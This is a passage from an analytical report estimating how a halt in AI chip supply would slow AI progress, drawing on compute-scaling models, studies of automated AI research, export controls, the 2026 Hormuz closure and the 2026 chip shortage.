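Time horizon grows in proportion to compute. If compute grows half as fast, time horizon does too, and if compute stops growing, time horizon eventually stops growing as well.

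The history alone can't prove this, because the number of AI researchers also grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025, and a model that attributed all the progress to researchers would fit those years about as well. Whitfill and colleagues tested how much this matters with a model in which both human researchers and experiments contribute to A. In that model, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth would cut it by about 90%, and the remaining growth would come from hiring more researchers.

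### The test on Llama and Qwen

The rule is useful for forecasting only if γ stays constant as models get bigger. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the developer used nearly the same methods at every size, so A is fixed and only training compute varies. They inferred Qwen's time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama, they ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

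If γ is constant, the logarithm of time horizon plotted against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line, with the same slope for both model families. The 30 data points cover about four orders of magnitude of compute. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single shared slope explained most of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

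The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. One reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest one short of data. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same accuracy in training, which raised R² to 0.949. The adjusted slope, γ, is about 0.45, so doubling the training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37%.

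This is decent evidence for the part of the model that links training compute to ability, although it comes from only two families. It doesn't test the other part, because algorithms were fixed by design. The result therefore can't show whether algorithms would stop improving if experiments stopped growing, which would matter a great deal after a chip cut-off.

### What the rule predicts for a flat chip stock

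Whitfill and colleagues first applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, on which compute keeps growing at about the old rate until around 2028 and then slows. Models would then succeed at half of month-long software tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as on the old trend. An 80% success rate on those tasks would come seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown starts. Any flattening in the effect of training compute would lengthen the delays. With the amount of flattening that best fits the Llama and Qwen data, even a one-week time horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

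A chip cut-off would be far more abrupt than a slowdown in OpenAI's budget. Instead of tripling in a year, the world's stock of AI compute would grow by a factor of about 1.07 if a tenth of chip production survived, or 1.2 if three tenths did. The rule compares growth rates, which are the logarithms of these factors:

- ln 1.07 / ln 3 ≈ 0.06
- ln 1.2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.17

Time horizon would then grow at about 6% of its former pace in the worse case, lengthening a doubling time of seven months to nine and a half years. In the better case, it would grow at about 17% of its former pace and double every three and a half years.

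Leading developers could do better than this for a while by taking a larger share of the world's stock of computing power. Epoch AI thinks they may do so within a few years even in peacetime, which would leave them less room to increase their share if the cut-off came late in the decade.

The trend behind the rule has also sped up. On the tasks METR updated in 2026, the doubling time is 196 days for 2019 to 2025, but only 131 days for the period since 2023. Epoch AI found that several measures of ability began improving faster at about the time the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in 2024. If compute growth did not speed up to match, part of recent progress has some other cause, and the rule would overstate the damage from a cut-off.

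### Why a freeze would bite slowly

The 6% and 17% figures are long-run rates of progress. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the time progress takes to settle at these rates, because the adjustment takes only months when compute is growing quickly. If compute stopped growing, it would take years.

Suppose that experimental compute stays constant from the day of the cut-off, t = 0, when algorithms stand at A₀ and are improving at a rate a. The equation for algorithms becomes

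dA/dt = a × A₀^β × A^(1−β)

and its solution is

A(t) = A₀ × (1 + βat)^(1/β)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving by about 3.5 times a year, which makes a roughly 1.25, with an uncertainty range of 0.67 to 3.6. Their value for λ/β, about 0.95, implies that β is close to 1 if doubling the experiments doubles the speed of research. With β = 1, the solution is A₀ × (1 + 1.25t), so algorithms gain the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking proportion of what developers already have. After two years of frozen computing power, algorithms are 3.5 times as good as at the start, about the same gain that one year used to bring.

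The gain in model capabilities is smaller because training runs have also stopped growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate from Whitfill and colleagues' work that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizon. The last column of the table uses that share.

| Year of the freeze | Algorithms at year's end (start = 1) | Algorithmic progress, compared with a normal year | Growth in time horizon, compared with a normal year |
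|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 65% | 30% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 35% | 16% |
| 3 | 4.75 | 24% | 11% |
| 4 | 6 | 19% | 9% |

On these numbers, a 20-month freeze would put developers about 15 months behind the old trend, in the middle of the 10 to 20 months estimated from an even split between compute and methods. A four-year freeze would put them about three years and four months behind. In both cases the delay is most of the length of the freeze, even though progress never stops.

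A smaller β would reduce the slowdown. If extra experiments interfere with each other, so that doubling them speeds research by less than double, β is lower for the same λ/β. With β = 0.5, two years of frozen computing power would bring about 1.3 normal years of algorithmic progress instead of one.

Developers could also keep their largest training runs growing for a time by moving compute away from experiments. In one check, Whitfill and colleagues assume that the final training run uses about a tenth of a developer's research and training compute, and experiments use the rest. Such a developer could quadruple its training run by cutting the compute for experiments by a third. That would equal about a normal year of growth in training compute, but the developer could do it only once, and its algorithms would improve more slowly afterwards.

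### How much compute new methods have needed

The freeze formula assumes that more experiments always help. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked at how much compute researchers had used to invent the methods in two leading downloadable models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He found 36 innovations in training the basic model and, for each, added up the operations in all the experiments the original paper reported.

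Many of the 36 innovations took little computing power to develop. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, trained every model in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight Nvidia chips. Nine of the innovations were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and needed almost no total computation, though some required many chips for a short test. Barnett estimated that researchers limited to eight H100s, or to the total computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, could still have made about half of the innovations.

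A chip cut-off would still leave the big developers with far more computing power than a typical innovation needs. Barnett projects that by 2028 the typical innovation will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025, enough to run more than a thousand such projects at once.

But the published papers leave out failed experiments, and often the large-scale trials that show whether an idea still works in a big model. Barnett calls his totals a lower bound on the computing power researchers used. His list also leaves out the methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret, and everything developers do to a model after its basic training, which has become a large part of the work.

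For innovations that needed substantial computation, the amount used rose about 2.5-fold a year. The effect of a freeze in computing power depends on why it rose. If researchers now need bigger and bigger experiments to identify good ideas, a fixed stock of chips would support less than a sixth as many experiments after two years. If they used more compute simply because they had more, they could go back to smaller experiments. Barnett expects some adjustment of this kind, since scarcity would push researchers to stop unpromising trials earlier and look for ideas that take little compute to test.

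Some evidence suggests that progress depends much more on compute. Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular improvements. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as training runs get larger, and only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. If that is right, many of those algorithmic gains would have been far smaller had compute stood still, and algorithms would improve more slowly in a freeze than the formula above suggests. Epoch AI also warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions could move estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten, and that better training data may explain much of what people call algorithmic progress.

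### Whether more researchers could replace chips

The freeze formula also assumes that the amount of thinking stays constant, although AI systems that do research could multiply it. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how far extra thinking can make up for missing compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and if it is below 1, they are complements. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

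*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates σ from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes. The paper's estimate is σ = 2.58, which means that when pay rose 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee.

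Whitfill and Wu then tried a version that counts only experiments near the size of the largest current models. Such experiments get more expensive as models grow, even when chips get cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and large experiments almost perfect complements.

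The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. In the version with large experiments, training compute also appears on the other side of the equation, so the equation largely relates the same numbers to themselves. The assumed ratio also makes the number of large experiments per company constant. That ratio is doubtful, because Whitfill's later paper with Snodin and Becker puts experiments at about nine tenths of a developer's research and training compute, while the paper with Wu implies a quarter.

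The higher estimate also depends on the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it from 2.58 to 1.49, and calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements. The estimates for large experiments stayed near zero or below in all of these checks. None of the data cover the period in which AI systems began doing a large part of the research.

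Experiments need more computing power over time mainly because the largest models keep growing. A chip cut-off would stop that growth, so a developer could run as many near-frontier experiments as before. If σ is near zero, that constant number would determine the pace of progress whatever the AI researchers did, and the freeze formula would describe the result well.

### An explosion without new chips

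In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI faster and faster without any growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues' model of time horizon excludes this possibility by assumption, because algorithmic progress in the model depends only on experimental compute.

Tadepalli models whether AI could still accelerate its own development if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. In the model, AI can improve in capability, which is the share of AI research tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much research it produces on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Greater efficiency is equivalent to having more AI researchers. Research tasks complement each other, so progress in either capability or efficiency can't make up for a lack of progress in the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck,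 and if only capability improves, a fixed AI workforce has to cover more and more tasks.

Good ideas also get harder to find, so efficiency and the limit that human-only tasks place on research must both rise fast enough to support the next round of research. Tadepalli defines the return on each as the number of times it doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1.

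For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the rate at which AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed standard by the growth rate of research staff at AI companies. The result is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, the model combines METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in its tests, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still had to do. The resulting return is 3.45, well above 1, though the range again includes values below 1.

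Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. An explosion followed in 49% of the draws. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws, and the speed of efficiency gains accounted for nearly half of the uncertainty about the outcome. No explosion occurred when efficiency gains were in their slowest fifth, while 85% of draws in the fastest fifth produced one. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the ranges reflect published estimates that disagree widely.

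This model fits a chip cut-off better than most because it holds chips fixed, but it has a large gap. It counts only the compute that AI researchers run on and leaves out the compute for their experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's main model includes experiments but not researchers. If AI research needs both, Tadepalli's 49% is probably too high for a world without new chips, and the table of frozen years above is probably too pessimistic.

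### Anthropic's faster pace in 2026

The best evidence on how much AI already contributes to AI progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI.

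The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The benchmarks use well-specified tasks with clear answers, so messier work may not have sped up as much. METR also couldn't publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors.

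A speed-up on this scale is a problem, though not necessarily a large one, for any rule that ties progress strictly to compute. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. METR compares training compute, so its comparison would miss this increase. Allowing for it brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives, because the company does not publish how much compute its experiments use.

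Tadepalli illustrates it with a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI made the workforce four times as productive and compute stayed fixed, software would progress about 2.1 times as fast. If compute also quadrupled, software would progress four times as fast. The formula can also be used to roughly estimate the effect of a cut-off. If research had two fifths of the expected compute after one year and a sixth after two, while labour grew as planned, software would progress at about two thirds of the expected speed at the end of the first year and a little under half at the end of the second.

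METR's finding doesn't show that AI progress could continue at its new pace without more chips, because the pace doubled while Anthropic was still adding them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

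### Before and after AI does the research

The freeze formula can show why the date of a cut-off matters. Suppose AI systems do all the thinking in AI research, and the number of them that a developer can run rises in proportion to A, as software gets more efficient. Labour then grows along with the algorithms it produces, which offsets some of the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If α is the weight of labour in research and 1 − α the weight of experiments, the formula keeps its shape, but b = β − λα replaces β:

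A(t) = A₀ × (1 + bat)^(1/b)

With β = 1, λ = 0.95 and the α of 0.67 that Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI, b is 0.36, so progress would still slow down, but much less than before. If b is zero, progress continues at its old rate, and if b is negative, it accelerates, which is a software-only intelligence explosion. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency, in which experiments don't count, corresponds to b = −0.07.

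The table applies these values to a two-year freeze, with the same starting pace and the same 46% share for algorithms throughout.

| Cut-off comes | What limits research | b | Algorithmic progress in two years | Behind trend after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI does the research | Experiments | 1 | 1.0 normal years | About 18 months |
| After | Experiments and AI labour | 0.36 | 1.4 normal years | About 16 months |
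| After | AI labour only | −0.07 | 2.2 normal years | About 12 months |

Some delay remains even in the last row, because training runs stop growing no matter who does the research. But the result is very sensitive to b. Tadepalli lists published estimates of the return to software research, and the highest central value is 1.89, for language models. If labour alone mattered, that would make b about −0.9, and the formula would reach infinity in under a year. Real progress can't do that, but if the return were anywhere near that high, a chip shortage would barely delay AI.

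A chip cut-off before AI research is automated would also delay that automation, because developers would be working towards it with training runs that no longer grew and algorithms that improved more slowly each year. Someone who wants a delay would therefore get the most from a cut-off that came while people were still needed for most of the research. After automation, each month of delay would hold back more progress than it would today, because AI would already be improving faster when the cut-off came.

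Outsiders can't easily judge how close the industry is to automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounded, though she calls this extrapolation naive. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's model Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

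All these extrapolations assume that chips keep arriving. If they are roughly right, at the time of a cut-off in early 2027 AI would already be doing much of the research but would still depend on people, which is somewhere between the first two rows of the table. By 2028, on Todd's dates, AI would be running most of the research, and a chip shortage would slow the research mainly by limiting experiments and the size of training runs.

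## What export controls and the supply shocks of 2026 have done to AI progress

No chip cut-off has happened, so estimates of its effect on AI are based on formulas. Smaller disruptions test these formulas only in part, because the world's stock of AI chips kept growing throughout. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022. In 2026, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off some of the gas and helium that Asian fabs rely on, and AI developers wanted far more chips than factories could make.

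### Four years of changing rules

American export rules sort chips mainly by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores almost 16,000, and the first threshold was 4,800. Nvidia repeatedly designed chips that fell just outside the rules, and officials rewrote the rules to cover them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a long expansion of the controls "in fits and starts".

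| Date | What changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States bars sales to China of fast AI chips with fast links between them, and of tools for advanced fabs | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, which calculate as fast as the barred chips but exchange data more slowly |
| October 2023 | New rules ignore the speed of the links, so they also cover the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the H20, with about a seventh of the H100's calculating speed but slightly faster memory |
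| December 2024 | The United States restricts sales of HBM to China | Huawei has to rely on stockpiles and Chinese-made memory |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | The Trump administration declines to enforce it and formally rescinds most of it in November 2026 |
| April 2025 | Washington requires a license to sell the H20 | It relents in July, but Chinese regulators discourage companies from buying the chip |
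| January 2026 | Washington allows sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory | Sales stall, and Nvidia gives the factory capacity to newer chips |
| November 2026 | Data centres abroad need a license to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Nvidia halts all sales to China |

In 2024, Huawei got around the controls by obtaining about 3 million processor dies from TSMC through a proxy company, enough for roughly as much computing power as 1 million H100s. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by March 2026. A 910C contains two dies and a 910B one, so these chips needed about 2.4 million dies, and TSMC could in principle have made all of them. It probably didn't, because packaging ruins some dies and Chinese fabs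 also make them, but much of what looked like China's own chip output came from Taiwan. In January 2025 the US government responded with a rule that fabs must treat advanced chips from unapproved designers as restricted unless they can show otherwise.

The H200 decision divided people who all wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared selling the chip to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, favoured the sales because he wanted Chinese companies to depend on TSMC too. If only the United States had AI that gave it a decisive military advantage, he argued, China's best move would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles without invading. On this view export controls make a chip cut-off more likely, though there is no sign yet that they have changed Beijing's plans.

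Before the November 2026 rule, Chinese companies couldn't import the best Nvidia chips but could legally rent them in Malaysia or Indonesia. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, said the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions. A data centre, or a group of linked ones, now needs a license if it provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, about 750 H100s. Existing sites have until mid-February 2027 to get one. The limit leaves enough computing power for many research experiments but not for training a frontier model.

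### What the controls did to China's computing power

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. Export controls on chipmaking tools account for much of this gap. Without ASML's EUV machines, Chinese fabs are stuck on 5 to 7 nm-class processes, and Epoch AI finds a large shortage of usable high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI also describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them.

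Cottier and Bye examined what this means for one site, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images and worked out how much heat, and therefore how much electricity, each building could handle. They excluded one zone as unlikely to hold AI chips because it had so few cooling towers. The other four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their computers, and three of them were already running. Cottier and Bye then assumed Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened.

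Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. It is probably among the largest AI data centres in China. Of the other Chinese sites reviewed closely, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed it. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger.

Chinese companies made up some of the shortfall by renting computing power abroad. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Авдеев, 2026), a Russian trade report that relays the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote use of foreign data centres at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. The 2027 figure now looks far too high, since the forecast came out three weeks before the American rule.

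Chinese developers were short of computing capacity even with rented chips. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it had run out of capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Moonshot then published the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that other organisations could run it on their own hardware.

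### How far behind the models are

Chinese models are surprisingly close to American ones, given how much less hardware Chinese developers have. Most published measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with proprietary ones. That is a fair stand-in for comparing the two countries now, because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but that wasn't always true.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days before an open-weight model's release a publicly available proprietary model first scored as well or better. The scores come from an index that combines several benchmarks. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled investors in January 2025, was 130 days behind. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December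 the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released.

The lag changes with small choices about what to count. Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, so counting from that date would make it 52 days instead of 64. On a different index, K3.1 Pro scored above three leading American models at launch and below only Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported. American companies also have models they haven't released, which would make the true gap longer. Other measurements give larger figures:

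| Measurement | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, combined benchmarks | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight models, its own capability index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight model, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
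| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The four-month average comes from Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated three. The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, where the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post analysing 17 benchmarks. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or by accident, but not towards questions they have never seen, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to ability. They also give the longest gap. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1.

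Whitfill and colleagues found that each doubling of training compute in Llama and Qwen models was associated with a 37% longer time horizon, which allows a rough check. Since 2022 the United States has received roughly seven times as much AI compute as China. If leading developers in the two countries differed by the same ratio in training compute and used equally good methods, the American models' time horizons should be about 2.4 times as long. That is 1.3 doublings, which takes about five and a half months at the pace METR has measured since 2023 and about eight months at the average pace from 2019 to 2025.

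Those figures are close to the measured gaps in cybersecurity and on private benchmarks, and longer than Raschka's. But a country's share of chips is a poor measure of how much compute its best company has, and renting abroad narrows the ratio. The check suggests only that a lag of several months is about what a sevenfold shortage should produce, so the small gap can be explained without assuming that compute doesn't matter.

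### Why the controls seem to have done so little

One explanation is that the controls really did have little effect. Researchers can develop many new methods on modest hardware, and Barnett concludes from his survey of past innovations that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which probably have enough chips already. He looked at where methods come from, not how good the finished models are, and his list probably overstates the Chinese contribution because companies tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek itself developed 5 of the 17 innovations he found in DeepSeek-V3.

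A second explanation is that Chinese developers were slowed but made up the loss with American resources. They smuggled in chips, rented them abroad, and trained on the outputs of American models (distillation). Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, relays reporting by *The Information* that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that this access was vital to training Kimi K3. If so, K3 is very weak evidence of what a Chinese company can do with the chips that American rules allowed into China.

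All of these routes are now closing. Washington cracked down on smuggling about a year ago, and the rule on remote access took effect on 19 November. Moonshot has dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Since September OpenAI and Anthropic have policed distillation much harder, and Chinese researchers report that the companies' newest models give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. According to the same reporting, DeepSeek researchers estimated internally in October that the gap was three to six months and could widen to nine if distillation became impossible. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the same nine-month figure. Chinese developers still have Huawei's and Alibaba's chips, and some will try to rent Nvidia chips through proxies.

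The third explanation is that the effect is delayed, because China can keep training for some time on the chips it already has. Huawei also had the dies from TSMC, which hid the weakness of Chinese fabs while the supply lasted. Meanwhile, American developers have been moving to newer chips that China can't buy, and the gap grows each year. A Council on Foreign Relations article on China's chip deficit estimates that if the United States had exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026, they would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

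The second explanation fits the evidence best, and the third is probably true as well. The record of the gap doesn't decide between them, because the gap at release is shorter than in 2025 on Raschka's index but slightly longer on Epoch AI's. If Chinese models are still only three or four months behind at the end of 2027, after a year with much less renting and distillation, the first explanation will look much stronger. A gap of nine months or more would show that the controls had been working and that access to American chips and models had hidden their effect.

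Even then, the controls would be a weak guide to the effects of a chip cut-off. China's compute kept growing under them, though more slowly. Chinese developers were also following others, which is much easier than leading, because they could read about methods that American companies had proved and copy the behaviour of models trained on far more chips. After a cut-off that hit everyone, there would be nobody further ahead to copy from. The small gap therefore understates how much a compute shortage would slow the frontier itself.

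The controls also left the total number of chips about the same. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains how this worked with the H200. The H200 uses the same TSMC wafers, memory and packaging lines as newer chips. When uncertainty over the rules stalled Chinese sales in March 2026, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered. By shifting supply to American developers, the controls may have slightly sped up frontier progress while slowing China's.

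### The closure of Hormuz

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. A fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium normally pass through the strait. Fabs use helium to cool wafers and as an inert gas. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, and gas prices in Asia and Europe rose about 70%.

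In April, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) predicted that AI chip production would continue even if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for many more months, because chip companies could afford much higher electricity prices. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's total, but this cost only about $3 billion, or roughly 3% of its revenue. If the price of power rose tenfold, electricity would cost about 30% of revenue, which TSMC could cover from its operating margin of more than 50%. Nvidia could also absorb some of the increase, since it keeps more than 70% of a chip's price after paying its suppliers.

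The same reasoning applied to helium. Chipmakers could outbid hospitals, laboratories and makers of optical fibre for the remaining supply, although moving it to Asia might be awkward. South Korea said it had enough to last through June, and SK Hynix and Samsung were arranging supplies from the United States. Taiwan's government said an unnamed "major" gas-producing country had promised to meet its needs.

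Epoch AI was more worried about data centres and their funding. Higher power costs could stop some planned projects in Europe and Asia, but not existing data centres, because an H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and rents for around $15,000. Iranian attacks hit Amazon and Oracle data centres in the Gulf, and Iran threatened Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI. Epoch AI thought the greatest risk was that Gulf investors with less oil income would put less money into AI, but the loss would be tens of billions of dollars a year, a small part of the industry's spending.

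The prediction about chips has held up. In November, Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter was still growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, had doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter. Chips ship 16 weeks after their dies are made, so any dies lost in March or April would have reduced sales by about August. One weak quarter might not show up in a trend that starts in 2024, but a long interruption would.

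This is good evidence that AI chipmakers can pay their way through a worldwide shortage of something they need in small amounts, but much weaker evidence about a blockade of Taiwan. While Hormuz was closed, Taiwan could still attract tankers from the United States or Australia by paying enough, but during a blockade they couldn't dock at any price. The episode also didn't test Epoch AI's suspicion that Taiwan would cut power to other businesses before it cut power to the fabs, because a 70% rise in the gas price was far too small to force that choice.

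The closure also came with warning, and there were alternative suppliers. Qatar supplied most of the missing helium, but the United States produces about a third of the world's total. Processor buyers have no comparable alternative to Taiwan. Epoch AI said its analysis could not cover a wider war or fighting that spread to other regions.

### A year without enough chips

In 2024 and 2025, a shortage of electricity for new data centres was the main limit on AI developers' access to computing power. By early 2026 the main limit was the chips themselves. CNAS documents this change with statements from the heads of nearly every large AI company and supplier. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand for its most advanced processes was about three times what it could supply. Its 2 nm lines had no free capacity until after 2028, and customers had booked all the capacity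 of its planned fourth fab in Arizona before construction began.

Chip output in 2026 depended on decisions made in 2023 and 2024, because a new fab takes two to three years to build. Cloud companies began spending far more on AI soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but TSMC's investment fell in both 2023 and 2024. Thompson calls TSMC a "brake" on the AI boom for this reason. The company raised its investment by 37% in 2025, to $41 billion, and planned $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026, but Wei told investors that this would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027.

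TSMC had good reasons to be careful. Nearly all of a chip manufacturer's costs are in its buildings and machines, so it loses heavily if customers disappear. Wei admitted he was "very nervous" about whether demand for AI was real. The three large memory makers had even more reason for caution, because past booms had ended in gluts that bankrupted most of their competitors. They had also cut investment while losing money in 2023 and 2024. Thompson argues that TSMC passed the risk to the cloud companies, which lose sales every month that they can't get enough chips.

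CNAS says a developer short of compute can limit its customers, raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or sell a worse product. Some of these responses have been public. Anthropic tightened Claude's usage limits at busy times of day. Renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, although hardware normally gets cheaper as it ages. Google reportedly cut its 2026 target from 4 million AI chips to 3 million because TSMC couldn't package enough of them.

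Other industries took much of the loss. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so expanding HBM production left less memory for phones and computers. Some memory prices rose more than sixfold in 2025, and analysts expected the number of smartphones sold in 2026 to fall 13%.

AI still improved quickly despite the export controls and supply shocks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's capability index in November, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 166. Anthropic gained those eight points in about ten weeks, compared with about four months at the 2026 rate of progress. METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before during the same period.

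The 2026 shortage doesn't show that chips matter less than people thought, because the compute sold each quarter was still rising about as fast as before. Developers would have bought more if it had been available. Formulas for a frozen stock of chips don't apply to such a year, and if progress depends on compute growth, we would expect it to have continued. No one can observe how fast AI would have improved in 2026 if TSMC had built more fabs in 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April that the most intense arguments inside the company were about how to divide up its compute, which suggests that researchers there thought they were losing something to the shortage.

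The events of 2026 are a better guide to how companies behave when chips run short. Companies kept training new models, at least at the frontier, and made customers and buyers of consumer electronics wait. That supports the assumption that developers would protect research for about a year after a cut-off by taking compute from customers. Meta also told investors that it would run some of its older data centres for longer than planned because it couldn't buy new servers fast enough, which supports the longer estimates of how long chips last.

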